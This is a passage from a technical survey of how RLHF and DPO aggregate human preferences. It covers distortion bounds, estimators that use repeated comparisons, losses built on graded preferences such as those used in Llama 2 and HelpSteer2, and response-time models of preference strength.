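The minimum distortion is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. The paper suggests a value for β by supposing that someone would pick a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1 per cent of the time. That gives β ≈ 4.6 and a minimum distortion of 2.34.

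The proof uses another minority with strong preferences. With β = 4.6, suppose 5 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95 per cent value the special response at 0 and each of the others at about 0.022. The special response has an average utility of 0.05, compared with 0.021 for any other, yet votes split evenly between any two responses. No method can therefore identify the special response from the choices except by guessing, which rarely works when there are many responses.

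Noise in people's choices helps reveal the intensity of their preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that when people choose with perfect reliability, their choices reveal nothing about intensity.

### Standard RLHF and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum distortion without assigning a score to each response. It uses win rates and treats alignment as a game between two players. Each player chooses a mix of responses, and the player whose response an annotator prefers wins. The solution is a mix that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. If three responses beat one another in a cycle by equal majorities, the solution gives each a probability of one third.

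Gölz and colleagues prove the guarantee by bounding the logistic curve with straight lines. For any two responses,

σ(β(u_A − u_B)) − ½ ≤ β(u_A/4 − ℓu_B), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality still holds when averages over people and responses replace the individual utilities. The Nash mix wins at least half the time against the mix with the highest average utility, so a quarter of the Nash mix's average utility must be at least ℓ times the highest possible average. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), and no method can guarantee less.

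The table gives the bounds for β ≈ 4.6, with and without a limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point.

| Method | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Standard RLHF | above 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential result for standard RLHF depends on which responses annotators compare. For example, with β still at about 4.6, 95 per cent of people might value response A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 5 per cent value B at 1 and the other two at 0. A then has about four times B's average utility and beats it in 70 per cent of direct comparisons. But B beats C slightly more often than A does (5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.0 per cent), so if nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. If the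 language model almost never writes C and has to stay near its starting point, training then pushes it from A towards B. The wrong ranking would be harmless if the language model could switch to C.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the original model tends to write. They prove that when the two distributions match, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion at most proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A mismatch increases the loss only moderately, unless the mismatch is extreme. These results make standard RLHF look much better than the original bound did, at least for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses.

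Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it does not recover average intensity either. With only two responses it picks the majority's favourite, so it chooses A in the example where a majority weakly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers the other response. The resulting ratio of 1.7 is within its guarantee of 2.07 for β = 4.

Information about who is asking can reduce the loss, because it lets a system give different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues extend the Nash guarantee to several overlapping groups at once, still with one comparison per person. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the system is free to choose it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Groupings unrelated to preferences don't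 improve the worst case.

### Linking votes to people

Developers can learn more by recording which votes came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two judgements per person are enough to estimate how much intensities vary, and they use this variance to correct the DPO loss. The correction comes from the approximation

mean of σ(d) ≈ σ(d̄) + ½σ″(d̄) · Var(d),

where d̄ is the average intensity and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In the population with a strong minority, d̄ is −0.5 and the variance is 5.25. Without the last term, the formula predicts that A wins 38 per cent of comparisons. With it, the prediction is 53 per cent, close to the true 52. The approximation will not always be this good, because it ignores every feature of the distribution except its mean and variance.

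Average intensity can be calculated exactly from choices if people fall into a known number of equally common types and one person of each type votes on every pair. A person's odds of choosing A over B are e^d, where d is the intensity of their preference for A. If the votes are independent, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are the product of the individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of the intensities. The log of these odds is therefore the number of types multiplied by the average intensity. Shirali and colleagues use this result to build a loss that trains only on unanimous pairs.

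For example, if seven people have an intensity of +1 and three have −4, their intensities add up to −5, so a unanimous vote for B is about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as one for A. The method correctly favours B, even though A wins most individual votes. But all ten people agree in only about one in 10,000 rounds of voting, and the method discards the other rounds.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of losses that train the language model directly on votes. With more than three types, any such loss that finds the right policy given unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can use the divided votes if they accept an approximation, or train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. Training separate models requires enough data on each type and more computation and storage.

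The researchers tested the unanimous-vote loss on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's ranking matched the true average in 93.9 per cent of test pairs, up from 89.6 per cent with standard training. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But they simulated new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so these results don't reflect the data that would be lost by discarding divided votes.

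### Asking the same person again

Repeated comparisons remove the need to sort people into types, because the noise in each person's choices gives a clue to their intensity. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats it takes to rank alternatives by average utility. Their examples are language models on a leaderboard, but the same mathematics applies to responses.

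Developers can estimate average intensity by taking the logit of the share of times each person chose A, then averaging across people. The logit is infinite for anyone who always makes the same choice. Capping the estimates at the largest possible intensity introduces a bias, because the estimate for someone whose true intensity is at the cap can be too low but never too high. Adding people does not remove this bias. It shrinks only inversely with the square root of the number of repeats per person, so developers would need four times as many repeats from each person to detect a difference in average utility half as large.

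Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithms in the logit with harmonic numbers. If someone compares a pair n times and chooses A on w of them, the estimate of their intensity is

H_w − H_(n−w), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

Four choices of A out of five give 2.08 − 1 = 1.08, and five out of five give 2.28 instead of infinity. The formula works because the logit is an infinite sum,

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …,

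and the expected value of the estimate is exactly the first n terms. The bias is whatever the remaining terms add up to. The next table applies the estimator to the weak majority and the strong minority.

| Comparisons per person | Majority (true value +1) | Minority (true value −4) | Average (true value −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.96 | +0.034 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −1.45 | +0.051 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.76 | +0.043 |
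| 4 | 0.89 | −1.99 | +0.023 |
| 5 | 0.93 | −2.18 | −0.003 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −2.74 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −3.25 | −0.27 |

The expected average has the wrong sign until each person has made five comparisons. Even then, it is so close to zero that it would take about a million people to put it two standard errors below zero. With ten comparisons each, about 800 people would be enough.

Estimates of the minority's intensity improve slowly because its members choose B 98 per cent of the time. Most of them choose B in all ten comparisons, as they would if their intensity were −6 or −8. The bias falls exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number needed rises only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that developers want to detect. But the rate depends on the strongest preferences in the population. For an intensity of −4, the bias falls slowly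 because each term in the sum is only slightly smaller than the last.

Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than this logarithmic growth. With n comparisons, the probability of any sequence of answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Two populations with the same averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ therefore produce the same distribution of answers. Because the logit is not a polynomial, their average intensities can still differ and can even have opposite signs. The earlier comparison between the divided population and the one in which everyone prefers A by 0.07 is an example with n = 1.

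A randomised version needs far fewer comparisons on average. The term pᵏ is the probability that someone's first k answers all favour A, so the method can estimate it by checking whether they do. It draws a random stopping point for each person, with longer runs increasingly rare, and gives later terms extra weight because it reaches them less often. It can also stop as soon as someone gives two different answers, since every later term is then zero. In simulations with five language models, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person for each pair.

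Methods that use repeats must also be able to overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to any method that never chooses a response that loses to every alternative, however many comparisons each person makes. Most well-regarded voting rules never choose such a response. In the two-group population, the response with the higher average utility is B, which loses its only contest by 48 to 52.

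### Are repeated answers independent?

The harmonic estimator assumes that each answer is an independent draw with the same probability. People who see the same comparison twice in an hour may remember what they chose. If everyone always repeated their first answer, each person's estimate would be H_n or −H_n, and the average across the two-group population would be 0.034 × H_n. That average would favour A at any number of repeats, and more strongly as the number grew.

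Leaving more time between repeats weakens people's memory of their earlier answers but gives their preferences time to change. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. When people form judgements on the spot, they may draw on the same considerations each time they answer in one sitting. Their answers would then agree more often than independent draws, making weak preferences look strong.

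Developers could check for this by varying the time between repeated judgements. If a person's preference is stable and the noise is independent, two answers a minute apart should match as often as two answers a week apart. The study in which ten people repeated their judgements after three days used only one interval, so it can't show whether agreement depends on the time between answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistent choices leaned in particular directions in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Annotators with no real preference would do little harm if they chose at random, since they would only pull the average towards zero. But if their choices lean one way because of the order or wording of the responses, repeating the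 comparison in the same form will reproduce the lean, and the estimator will count it as a preference.

Repeats are also scarce in existing data. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and those votes were spread over different prompts. Response times might substitute for repeats, since Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that adding them to single choices can make the average preference identifiable.

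Xing's result implies that even perfectly independent repeated choices can't separate intensity from consistency. If the minority cared no more than the majority but chose four times as consistently, the true average would favour A, but the estimator would still favour B.

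## Asking annotators how strongly they prefer

Developers who can't ask each annotator the same question ten times can instead ask how strong each preference is. A typical scale has three or four grades on each side, such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Developers turn the grades into numbers and must choose how those numbers affect training.

### Two ways to use a grade

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B with grade m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". As before, Δ is the reward margin in favour of A. The ordinary loss, −log σ(Δ), ignores the grade. The margin loss subtracts the grade from the reward margin,

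−log σ(Δ − m),

and the scaled loss multiplies the penalty by it,

−m log σ(Δ).

The slope of each loss determines how hard training pushes the reward margin Δ upwards. Its magnitude is 1 − σ(Δ) for the ordinary loss, 1 − σ(Δ − m) for the margin loss and m(1 − σ(Δ)) for the scaled loss. The table gives these values for a pair graded "much better".

| Current margin | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
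|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

At a reward margin of 3, the margin loss has the same gradient as the ordinary loss has at 0. The scaled loss is equivalent to including the pair three times in the data, so its gradient is always three times that of the ordinary loss.

Neither sets a finite target margin for a pair on which all annotators agree, and the ordinary loss doesn't either. With enough training, the typo pair therefore still gets a very large margin, even if everyone calls the clean copy only "slightly better". For such pairs, the grade affects how quickly the margin grows, which matters mainly when training is short.

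The two losses differ most when annotators disagree. Suppose ten people vote on an isolated pair, seven for A and three for B, and each vote is a separate training record. A slight preference has grade 1 and a strong one has grade 3.

| Votes | Mean grade | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slight | +0.4 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| All strong | +1.2 | 0.85 | 3.29 | 0.85 |
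| Slight for A, strong for B | −0.2 | 0.85 | 1.31 | −0.25 |

The last three columns show the best-fitting margins. For the scaled loss, the upward and downward pushes balance at

Δ = log(sum of grades for A / sum of grades for B).

In the last row, the grades sum to 7 for A and 9 for B, so the scaled loss favours B even though most people chose A. If grades measured intensity on a common scale, this loss would rank the two responses of an isolated pair by average utility. It would not recover the size of the difference, because tripling every grade leaves the ratio of the sums unchanged.

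The margin loss favours the majority in all three rows. Its largest margin goes to the pair with strong feelings on both sides, because each strong vote for A pushes the reward margin up at almost full strength until it nears 3, and there are more such votes for A than for B. Zhang and colleagues wanted small margins on these pairs.

### From Llama 2 to HelpSteer2-Preference

The margin loss became well known through Meta's Llama 2 chat models. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and graded their preference on a four-point scale: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way. It tried two sets of offsets in the margin loss and measured accuracy on its own helpfulness data.

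| Offsets, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The offsets raised overall accuracy by about half a point, with the largest gain on the clearest pairs, which the researchers considered the most important. These accuracy figures don't show whether the margins had become better measures of preference strength, and a histogram of the scores gives some reason to doubt that they had. The offsets pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger offsets pushed them further. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

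Meta then dropped the offsets. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), their benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. Annotators still graded their preferences on four levels, but Meta used the grades to filter the data, training on the top two levels and discarding pairs with similar responses. In effect, this is a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The filter would remove a pair that differs only by a typo, so the margin for that pair would depend entirely on what the reward model learned from other pairs. Such a filter may be justified if slight preferences are mostly noise, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated slight preferences less reliably than strong ones.

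Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and compared it with the other two. They collected new graded comparisons for the HelpSteer2 pairs, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie, and trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models on about 6,800 of them. They compared the three losses twice, the second time starting from a model they had already trained to predict ratings of individual responses.

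| Loss | RewardBench accuracy, from scratch | RewardBench accuracy, starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The rating model scored 93.0 per cent before this extra training, so only the scaled loss improved on it. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of about half a point. The ordinary and margin losses tied in the first column, but the margin loss was 4.1 points better on safety and 3.1 points worse on reasoning.

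Wang and colleagues attribute the scaled loss's advantage to using the grades more effectively. The scaled loss doesn't require the scores of two responses to differ by any particular amount. When they used the three losses to train language models with DPO, the advantage was hard to detect. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with an AI judge, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of about 3 points either way.

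*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* later tested the margin loss in DPO using HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model scored the margin-trained model's answers higher than those of ordinary DPO on 50.6 per cent of 800 prompts for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 54.8 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter one. Only the second result is distinguishable from an even split. Together, these experiments suggest that grades help a little.

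### Learning where each grade begins

Both losses depend on numbers that the developers choose, and nothing in the data says that "much better" should count for three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data, using a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. In their model, an annotator perceives the reward margin Δ plus some logistic noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. If ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ are the thresholds for the three grades in favour of A, then

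P(grade k for A) = σ(ζₖ₊₁ − Δ) − σ(ζₖ − Δ),

where ζ₄ is infinite. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for B are the same numbers with a minus sign, and anything between −ζ₁ and ζ₁ is a tie.

If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the reward margin is 1, the model predicts that 12 per cent of answers will be "A is much better", 26 per cent "better", 24 per cent "slightly better" and 20 per cent ties, while 18 per cent will favour B.

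This gives weak grades a finite best-fitting margin. If every annotator calls the clean copy "slightly better", that margin is 1.0, halfway between the first two thresholds. The typo pair's margin therefore stays small despite complete agreement, however long training lasts.

The top grade has no upper threshold, and its loss is −log σ(Δ − ζ₃). This is the margin loss with a learned offset, so it has the same problem with divided pairs. With a threshold of 3, seven strong votes for A and three for B again give a margin of 3.29. At that margin the model gives a strong vote for B a probability of only 0.2 per cent, although 30 per cent of the votes were strong votes for B. The model assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, so it can't represent two opposed camps. The mean-and-spread model of Zhang and colleagues can represent more disagreement by widening the spread.

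Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model can place every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. So for a flexible reward model, the scale of the margins depends partly on the size of that penalty.

They trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark of pairs with a known better response. The next table averages their results over the six combinations of language model and training data. A fixed rule set the soft labels in this comparison, for example 95 per cent for the strongest grade and 65 per cent for the weakest.

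| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels from grades | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |

Symmetric thresholds did best on average and in 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. An older loss did best in 4 of the other 5, so the advantage is inconsistent. The asymmetric version, which learns separate thresholds for each direction, did no better than the margin loss.

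A second test is more relevant to what margins mean because it checks their size. The researchers used reward margins to predict the grades of 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs. The model with symmetric thresholds came within one grade of the human label for 72.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 37 to 49 per cent for models trained with the older losses, for which the researchers fitted thresholds after training. Learning the thresholds during training therefore produces margins that follow reported preference strength much more closely.

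The researchers also report that when the model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, its average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary reward model. Some of this difference may be due to scale, since the penalty on thresholds probably shrinks all the model's margins, including those on pairs it ranks correctly.

### Grades as estimates of agreement

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats a graded answer as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer a response. Its annotator guideline defines "slightly better" to mean that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the response. On a five-level scale, the possible answers are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The soft-label loss uses each answer in place of a vote share.

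The method rests on one assumption, marginal unbiasedness, which means that the average of Z over annotators equals the population's agreement rate p for that pair. Individual annotators can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out. The best-fitting margin is then the logit of p, as it is with ordinary votes.

A graded answer can be much more precise than a vote. When 70 per cent of people prefer A, a single vote has a variance of 0.21. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of annotators answer "slightly better", scored as 0.75, and the other 20 per cent call it a tie, scored as 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the variance is only 0.01, so one such answer gives as much information about the agreement rate as 21 votes. In experiments with simulated labels, reward models trained on finer scales were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on other data.

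The assumption fails if annotators use the grades to report intensity. The soft label is then the mean grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Votes | True agreement rate | Average of Z | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten slightly prefer A | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Seven strongly prefer A, three strongly prefer B | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Seven slightly prefer A, three slightly prefer B | 70% | 60% | 0.41 |

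The margin now follows average reported intensity, but the scale counts a strong preference as only twice a slight one. The typo pair (first row) therefore still ranks above the sensitive request (second row). The sensitive request ranked higher in the earlier invented scoring, which counted a strong preference as five times a slight one.

The HelpSteer3 data suggest that annotators don't naturally use "slightly better" to mean 75 per cent agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared one annotator's withheld judgement with the others', using only pairs where the others agreed on the better response. When the others' average grade was between 1 and 1.5, the withheld judgement matched theirs 96 per cent of the time. Selecting these pairs raises the figure, as would any removal of outlying labels before the dataset's release. But a gap of 21 points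 is large, and we would expect it if people use "slightly better" for small differences that most of them can see. Annotators might answer differently if they were given the guideline, but they would then be predicting other people's choices instead of reporting their own.

### Turning quality scores into targets

A more direct approach is to set the size of the margin in advance. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, start from a quality score for each response. If the scores of A and B differ by m, the soft label for A is

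σ(γm),

where γ is a constant that the developers tune. The best-fitting margin is therefore exactly γm. With γ = 1/3, responses rated 10 and 1 get a margin of 3, and responses rated 10 and 7 get a margin of 1. Unlike the scaled loss, this method keeps the relative sizes of the quality gaps.

Whether those gaps represent intensity depends on where the scores come from. Kim and colleagues used two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10, so the gap is one AI judge's opinion. The other dataset contained answers to Reddit posts, scored by upvotes minus downvotes. A large gap there may mean that many people slightly preferred an answer, or that many people saw it.

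On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the Reddit data with this method scored 7.23, compared with 6.49 for ordinary DPO. With UltraFeedback, the method scored 7.53 and ordinary DPO scored 7.40. Using the same soft label for every UltraFeedback pair gave only 7.12, so restraining the margins does not fully explain the benefit there. The method also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 to 10 percentage points on a collection of earlier preference datasets.

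The method did less well with human grades. When *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* applied it to HelpSteer3, the trained models won 49.1 and 45.8 per cent of comparisons against ordinary DPO. The best value of γ was 2.2, the largest tested. It turns "slightly better" into a soft label of 90 per cent and "much better" into one of 99.9 per cent, so the labels were close to hard ones.

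### When annotators mean different things by the same word

All these methods need a grade for each pair, and developers with several annotators usually average the grades, which mixes intensity with agreement again. Suppose four people grade the typo pair and the sensitive request on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | Typo | Sensitive request |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | +1 | +3 |
| Annotator 2 | +1 | +3 |
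| Annotator 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Annotator 4 | +1 | −3 |
| Mean grade | +1 | +1 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 75% |

Both pairs enter training as "slightly better", although everyone has a slight preference in one and most people have a strong preference in the other. A developer who wants average utility might accept this, since the mean is the right summary if the grades are on a common scale. But a developer who wants the margin to reflect agreement can't recover that agreement from the label.

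When preparing HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped pairs where those three grades were more than 2 apart, and pairs whose rounded average was 0. Under these rules, the sensitive request keeps the grades 3, 3 and 1 and gets a label of +2, while the grade from the person who strongly preferred the refusal is discarded. The procedure raised weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.49 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues treat this as a gain in data quality. If much of the disagreement comes from taste, as Zhang and colleagues argue, some of the gain comes from deleting opinions that people really held.

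Annotators may not all use the scale in the same way. If annotator 4 uses the end of the scale for every preference, however mild, their −3 could mean the same as someone else's −1. Changing it to −1 would raise the mean for the sensitive request from 1 to 1.5.

The many-facet Rasch model has long been used in research on ratings to fix part of this problem. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version for scores that judges give to language models. It estimates each judge's severity together with the quality of the models and the difficulty of the tasks, and it doesn't assume that the steps of the rating scale are equally wide. Without this correction, a mediocre answer rated by a lenient judge can score higher than a good answer rated by a strict one, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same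 model to a questionnaire of ten rating questions. It treats a poor fit as a sign of trouble with the questions or the raters, rather than a reason to change the Rasch model.

Severity matters less when one person compares two responses, because a strict annotator is strict about both. But annotators still differ in how large a difference has to be before they call it "much better". Describing this would take a separate set of thresholds for each annotator rather than a single severity number. Afsharrad and colleagues use one set for everyone. They showed that learned thresholds can absorb a distortion shared by all annotators. When they moved every training label by one grade, RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, staying between 81 and 85 per cent. That test provides little evidence about annotators who distort the scale in different ways, and they did not try personal thresholds.

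Personal thresholds would still not determine the unit in which intensity is measured. If someone's intensities, thresholds and noise all doubled, that person would give the same grades. Developers would have to assume, for example, that everyone's preferences are equally strong on average, which would remove any real difference between people who care a lot and people who care little. Kaufmann and colleagues make a weaker assumption and only rank each annotator's stated strengths against that person's other answers.

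Noise can also differ between prompts. The main method in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* subtracts the grade m from the reward margin Δ and divides the result by a scale q learned for each prompt, giving the loss −log σ((Δ − m)/q). In the version that also corrects for response length, the eight-billion-parameter model won 65.3 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, compared with 56.6 per cent when q was fixed at 1. The learned scale seems useful, but it doesn't measure noise. The paper proves that a single pair can't determine q even if the true strength is known, and most prompts in the data have only one pair. Its analysis of HelpSteer3 also can't establish whether a higher grade reflects a larger difference in reward or less noise.

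Another option is to replace the words with a unit that people already share. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks annotators how much they would pay for one response over the other. Training on these amounts reduced the mean squared error in reward differences by 56 per cent compared with training on choices alone, so the amounts contained information about strength that the choices did not. The paper acknowledges that amounts from different annotators may not be comparable. Ten dollars can mean much less to a wealthy annotator than to a poor one, so adding up the amounts would give the wealthy annotator more influence over the margin.

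## Response times and other indirect signals of strength

Grades and prices take extra effort to collect, so developers can instead look for evidence of strength in how people choose, such as how long they take. People tend to pick quickly when one option seems much better and hesitate when two seem about equal. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose faster between foods when their preference was stronger, and took longer over risky options when they were nearly indifferent.

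### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

Psychologists have explained this pattern since the 1970s with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, someone comparing responses A and B keeps a running tally that starts at zero. Impressions in favour of A raise the tally, and those in favour of B lower it. The person chooses A when the tally reaches +b, or B when it reaches −b. At time t the tally is vt plus random noise with variance t. The drift v is how much better the person finds A, and the boundary b is how much evidence the person wants before deciding.

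If f₀(t) describes how an indifferent person's response times are distributed, the probability density for choosing A at time t is

½ f₀(t) · exp(bv − v²t/2).

The formula for choosing B is the same, with −bv in place of bv. The odds of choosing A over B are therefore e^(2bv) at every response time, so the probability of choosing A, ignoring response times, is σ(2bv). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a margin of 2bv. A higher boundary b makes a person's choices more consistent, since a more cautious person chooses against their own preference less often.

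The times contain information that the choices lack. The average time to decide is

b · tanh(bv) / v,

or b² for someone who is indifferent. The next table sets b = 1 and gives intensity on the scale of reward margins, 2bv. One unit of time is the average an indifferent person takes.

| Intensity for A | Probability of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
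| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between intensities of 4 and 8, the probability of choosing A rises by less than 2 percentage points, but the average response time halves. Response times are therefore most useful for distinguishing between strong preferences, which is hard to do from choices alone. A single response time is still weak evidence. At an intensity of 1, the standard deviation is 0.74, almost as large as the average.

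### Which votes arrive first

Some conclusions from response times don't depend on the details of the drift-diffusion model. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) assume only that a larger perceived difference leads to a faster choice. Suppose that one curve relating strength to speed applies to every answer. The answers given within two seconds are then those whose intensity, for either option, is above some cut-off. If A leads B among the answers given by every possible deadline, then A also leads B among the answers above every cut-off. The average intensity must therefore favour A, whatever the shape of the distribution.

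Their analysis concerns one person's noisy choices, but the argument also works for pooled votes if the same curve applies to everyone. In the population where 70 per cent prefer A by 1 and 30 per cent prefer B by 4, if nobody's choices are noisy, the votes for B arrive first and A overtakes later. Neither response leads at every deadline, so the rule is inconclusive, whereas a simple count of votes would favour A even though its average utility is lower.

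Kaufmann and colleagues report that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer also show that stronger assumptions about the noise allow predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. Measuring the average intensity, rather than just its sign, requires a full model of how people decide.

### One timed choice from each person

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model to estimate average preference intensity from anonymous annotators who each make one choice. In this setting, choices alone cannot identify even the sign of the average. The method multiplies each vote (+1 for A, −1 for B) by a weight that depends on the response time, then averages the results.

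The weight has to make the average correct for every mixture of preferences. For someone with drift v, the average vote is tanh(bv), and the model implies that the vote and the time are independent once v is fixed. The weight must therefore average v/tanh(bv) for that person, so that the product is v. Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth function of time does this for every v:

w(t) = Σ (cₖ²/t − 1) e^(−cₖ²/2t) / Σ (−1)ᵏ cₖ e^(−cₖ²/2t), where cₖ = (2k + 1)b,

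and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For quick answers it is close to b/t − 1/b. Multiplying the weight by 2b puts each vote on the scale of reward margins. The table again uses b = 1.

| Response time | What a vote for A adds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.01 |

No single entry is a sensible estimate of one person's intensity. The errors cancel only when the entries are averaged. The average is +1 for the weak majority, −4 for the strong minority and −0.5 for the whole population, which is the correct answer. If the model holds and the boundary is known, about 300 people are enough to put the estimate two standard errors below zero. The harmonic estimator, which uses only choices, needed about 800 people making ten comparisons each.

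Developers don't know the boundary, so the method estimates it from the quickest answers. Almost nobody decides very quickly if the boundary is high, and those who do mostly owe it to a lucky run of noise rather than to a strong preference. Let L(λ) be the average of e^(−λt) over all response times. When λ is large, only the quickest answers contribute to L(λ), and −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b. The approach is slow. For indifferent people with a boundary of 1, this formula gives 0.88 with the λ that the researchers use for 1,000 answers and 0.93 with the one for a million. They remove most of this bias by combining two values of λ:

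b ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

With this estimate of b in the weight, the method converges on the true average as the number of people grows. Its distortion therefore approaches 1, which is lower than any method can guarantee from one untimed choice per person. To handle many pairs, the method represents each response as a list of features and fits the weighted votes with ordinary linear regression. Nobody has yet trained a language-model reward model this way.

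The simulations used between 1,000 and 10 million choices generated by a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1.25. As the data grew, the error of the estimate that used response times kept falling, while the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate, which used only choices, levelled off. The remaining error can be small. For two responses with drifts spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, the formulas imply that the choice-only estimate settles at 0.22 instead of the true mean of 0.25. Using response times removes this error of about 11 per cent, but the choice-only estimate already ranks the two responses correctly.

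The test on human data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person, took the average of those models as the truth and tried to recover it from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the estimate using response times had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with that average (an angle of roughly 4°), compared with about 0.994 (roughly 6°) for the estimate using choices alone.

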